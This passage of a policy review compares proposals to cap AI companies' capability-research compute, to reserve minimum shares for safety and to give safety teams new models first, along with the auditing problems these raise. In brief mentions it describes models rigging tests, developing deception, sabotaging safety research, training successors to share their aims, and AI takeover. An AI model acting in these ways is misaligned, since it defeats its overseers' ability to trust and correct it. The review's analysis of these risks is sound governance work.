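| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Research with little effect on capability, which includes most of what they would count as safety research, nearly triples. But it receives only 7 of the 46 points that capability work loses, while customers receive 32, so the cap is mainly a way to slow capability research. Still, safety's share of all research rises from 6 to 37 percent. If the pace of capability research varies with the square root of its compute, as Gan assumes, that pace falls by about 45 percent, and the compute for safety research per capability step rises to about five times its previous level.

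Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to put stronger rules in place, such as an international agreement. They say they are not very confident in any one detail of the proposal.

Auditing is the hardest part. Larsen and Dean do not think their basic method would work against companies that tried to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent. That error would also be larger than the entire 4 percent for non-capability research in their example. Audits that could enforce a loose cap on capability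 research might therefore be too imprecise to check a small quota for safety.

A company could report wrong figures without anyone lying. Larsen and Dean worry especially about research run on computers that the company's records don't cover, and about capability work that staff classify as something else. They expect legal liability to make chief executives and boards check their own figures more carefully.

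### What counts as capability research

Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capability research that experts can apply consistently and that keeps a cap on such research effective even if companies relabel or adjust their projects. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They reject it because a strict cap would then prevent companies from doing any safety research, and because serving customers spreads the power of AI and knowledge of what it can do.

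They therefore exempt some narrowly defined safety work and product development, and suggest dropping one or both exemptions if it proves too hard to judge what qualifies. Their rule hardly affects projects that use little compute, so a researcher working on alignment theory could carry on much as before, however the work was classified.

The rule is harder on safety research that needs many chips. Because Westover and Sheffield prefer to err towards counting a project as capability work, a large experiment on how deception develops during training might fall under the cap. It would then compete with commercial projects for the company's remaining capability compute. The cap could therefore displace some of the safety research that most resembles ordinary model training. A looser rule would protect that research but make it easier for companies to relabel capability work as safety work.

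### Minimum shares for safety

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, avoid most of the classification problem by requiring publication. One of their options would require at least 70 percent of a company's compute to go to outside customers and at least 25 percent to "transparent" safety work, leaving no more than 5 percent for everything else, including secret capability research. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from that safety work, with limited exceptions, instead of having to decide whether a project was really about safety.

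If a company had to share the research it did under the safety quota, it would have less reason to cheat, because any capability research it counted toward the quota would go to its rivals. The rule would also discourage some honest work. If a method for stopping models from rigging their tests also made them better programmers, the company would have to either share it or study it within the remaining 5 percent.

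Publication does little to prevent waste. A company could meet a 25 percent quota by running experiments ten times as large as necessary, or by having agents repeat one another's work, and still publish all of it. The random project descriptions that Larsen and Dean propose might expose the worst cases if a competent reader checked them. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure AI capabilities and adjust the required shares. Those measurements would show whether a rule was slowing capability research, but not whether the safety research was any good.

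Lifland and colleagues would ultimately prefer a rule that limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company, which might have to stay below, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies would gain nothing from wasteful safety research, because only research that lowered their assessed risk would help them. But 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent a year. The assessments would also be subjective, which Lifland and colleagues admit makes the rule more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

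ptd calls for a 25 percent quota that would take effect by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and would rise after that. The percentage comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. The 205-point threshold seems to come from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 to 6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169.

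If the danger doubles with every 5 points, as ptd assumes, AI would become as dangerous as Chernobyl after seven or eight doublings, at a score of about 203 to 208. ptd calls this assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate. The nuclear comparison is no stronger, because spending on the safety of a well-understood machine is a poor guide to how much research a poorly understood one needs. ptd's political argument is better. A company might accept 25 percent, and that precedent could make stricter rules easier to introduce later.

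These percentages also refer to different totals. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Excluding salaries, a third of the research budget would be about 23 percent of all compute for the company in Larsen and Dean's example. A quota of 25 percent of that company's total compute would be 37 percent of its research compute.

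### New models for safety researchers first

A company could also favour safety without reallocating any chips, by letting safety researchers use each new model before capability researchers do. The forecast of ten research areas, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, recommends this kind of preferential access because it predicts that AI will speed up most capability research first.

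Suppose each new model doubles a team's output, new models arrive every six months, and safety teams get each one three months early. The safety teams would have the better model half the time, so their output relative to capability teams would average 1.5 times what it would be with equal access. The advantage would be smaller if they lacked the compute to run the model or the people to check its work. They would also be the first to depend on a model that nobody had studied for long, which would be a problem if it sabotaged their research.

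Lifland and colleagues propose a related rule for AI research in general, under which companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months or so earlier. This would slow development and delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or train their successors to share their aims. If the rule exempted safety research, safety teams could use new models about nine months before capability teams, but auditors would again have to tell safety work from capability work.

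In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo rate compute caps as about as good as deployment delays, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more lasting effects. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers to restrict companies' internal use of new models. Delays are no easier to enforce than caps. Lifland points out that auditors would have to check every internal job for forbidden models and make sure the company was not using another company's public model for the same research.

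### Who gives up the compute

A company that gives safety more compute has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan's model compares these options by how much danger each prevents per unit of service that customers lose. It covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts. In the model, a regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, but customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have had in that period, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

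Suppose customers give up the compute. The value they get from it is proportional to its square root, so an 11.5 percent loss of services corresponds to cutting their share of compute from 45 to 35.2 percent. The regulator can move the difference to safety, raising its share from 5 to 14.8 percent, while capability research continues at its old pace.

If the compute comes from capability research instead, AI advances more slowly and safety researchers have more time before each new capability arrives. At this allocation, taking a point of compute for safety from capability research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than taking it from customers. But customers wait longer for better models and for the chips the company will free up when it finishes capability research. How much the wait hurts them depends on how many of those chips they could use.

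| Customers' share of compute after capability research ends | Danger prevented per unit of lost service, using customers' compute | Danger prevented per unit of lost service, using research compute | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (they can use all the freed chips) | 0.084 | 0.062 | customers |
| 63.5% | 0.084 | 0.084 | equal |
| 45% (they can use none of them) | 0.084 | 0.111 | capability research |

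The 63.5 percent threshold depends on the other assumptions. It rises if the regulator lets customers lose more, because each further cut to their compute hurts more than the last. If capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute, it is the better source of compute even when customers could use every freed chip. Gan notes that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which favours taking the compute from capability research.

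Gan finds that, in the baseline, the regulator can cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent just by giving safety more of customers' compute early on. If the probability starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14. Letting the regulator cut capability research too lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

These forecasts are not independent, because the 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, as it does in Gan's race model. The project also judged that a strict safety regime would lower it to 40 percent, and Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. Reproducing that drop requires safety research to be very productive. Each month of it, at the original 5 percent of compute, removes about 8 percent of the remaining danger, so eight months halve that danger.

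The two headline results are also nearly the same, because in both the extra safety research roughly halves the total hazard, the quantity from which Gan calculates the probability. If safety research were much less productive than the AI Futures Project's judgement implies, the same compute would lower the risk by much less. The comparison between customers and capability research is more useful than the probabilities, because the threshold stays the same whether the starting risk is 75 or 25 percent.

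### Rivals and reversals

Gan assumes a regulator that can see how one company uses its compute and can enforce any split. Gan accounts for rivals only through a 12-month limit on delays. In reality, companies outside the rule could keep racing, or catch up while the others held back. Lifland and colleagues argue that a rule for American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advanced methods to steal. This argument supports a short delay better than a long one, since foreign companies can also do their own research.

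Verified disclosures could give rivals the openness that makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's models. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) doubts that governments are ready to use such disclosures. Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI eventually, but argues that nobody agrees on what this would mean in practice. Policymakers may therefore adopt a flawed version, Leicht argues, if nobody works out a better one first.

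A slowdown could also make AI development faster once it ends. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises a plan in which the United States and China halt software progress but keep building chips. The chips could help safety research, but if the agreement collapsed, both countries could use them to develop AI far faster than before. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap carries a milder form of this risk. If their example company dropped the cap, capability research could rise from 19 percent of its compute back to 64 percent and, by Gan's square-root rule, run 1.8 times as fast.

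Better methods can accumulate in the same way. Lifland warns that if a rule only delays large training runs, researchers will keep finding improvements, and the next approved run could use them all at once. This is a reason to limit the compute for experiments as well.

### Whether safety research could use so much compute

The Superalignment team wanted far more compute than it got, so a shortage of chips was holding it back in 2023 and 2024. It doesn't follow that safety researchers today could make good use of 25 percent of a much larger total. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows only 36 percent faster when safety's share of compute rises from 5 to 14.8 percent, and 62 percent faster when the share rises to 25 percent. This curve is another of Gan's assumptions, but steeply diminishing returns seem plausible when people must still decide what to test.

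AI agents could make it easier to use a large share of compute reserved for safety, since a few researchers can now keep thousands of chips busy. But until people build more evaluations, the agents would probably use it for work that has a score to improve, like the trials at Anthropic.

This weakens Gan's case for giving safety most of its extra compute early, because a field that is short of evaluations would waste many of the first chips it received. A quota that rises with capability, as ptd proposes, would give safety teams time to hire and build evaluations, if they began well before the quota took effect.
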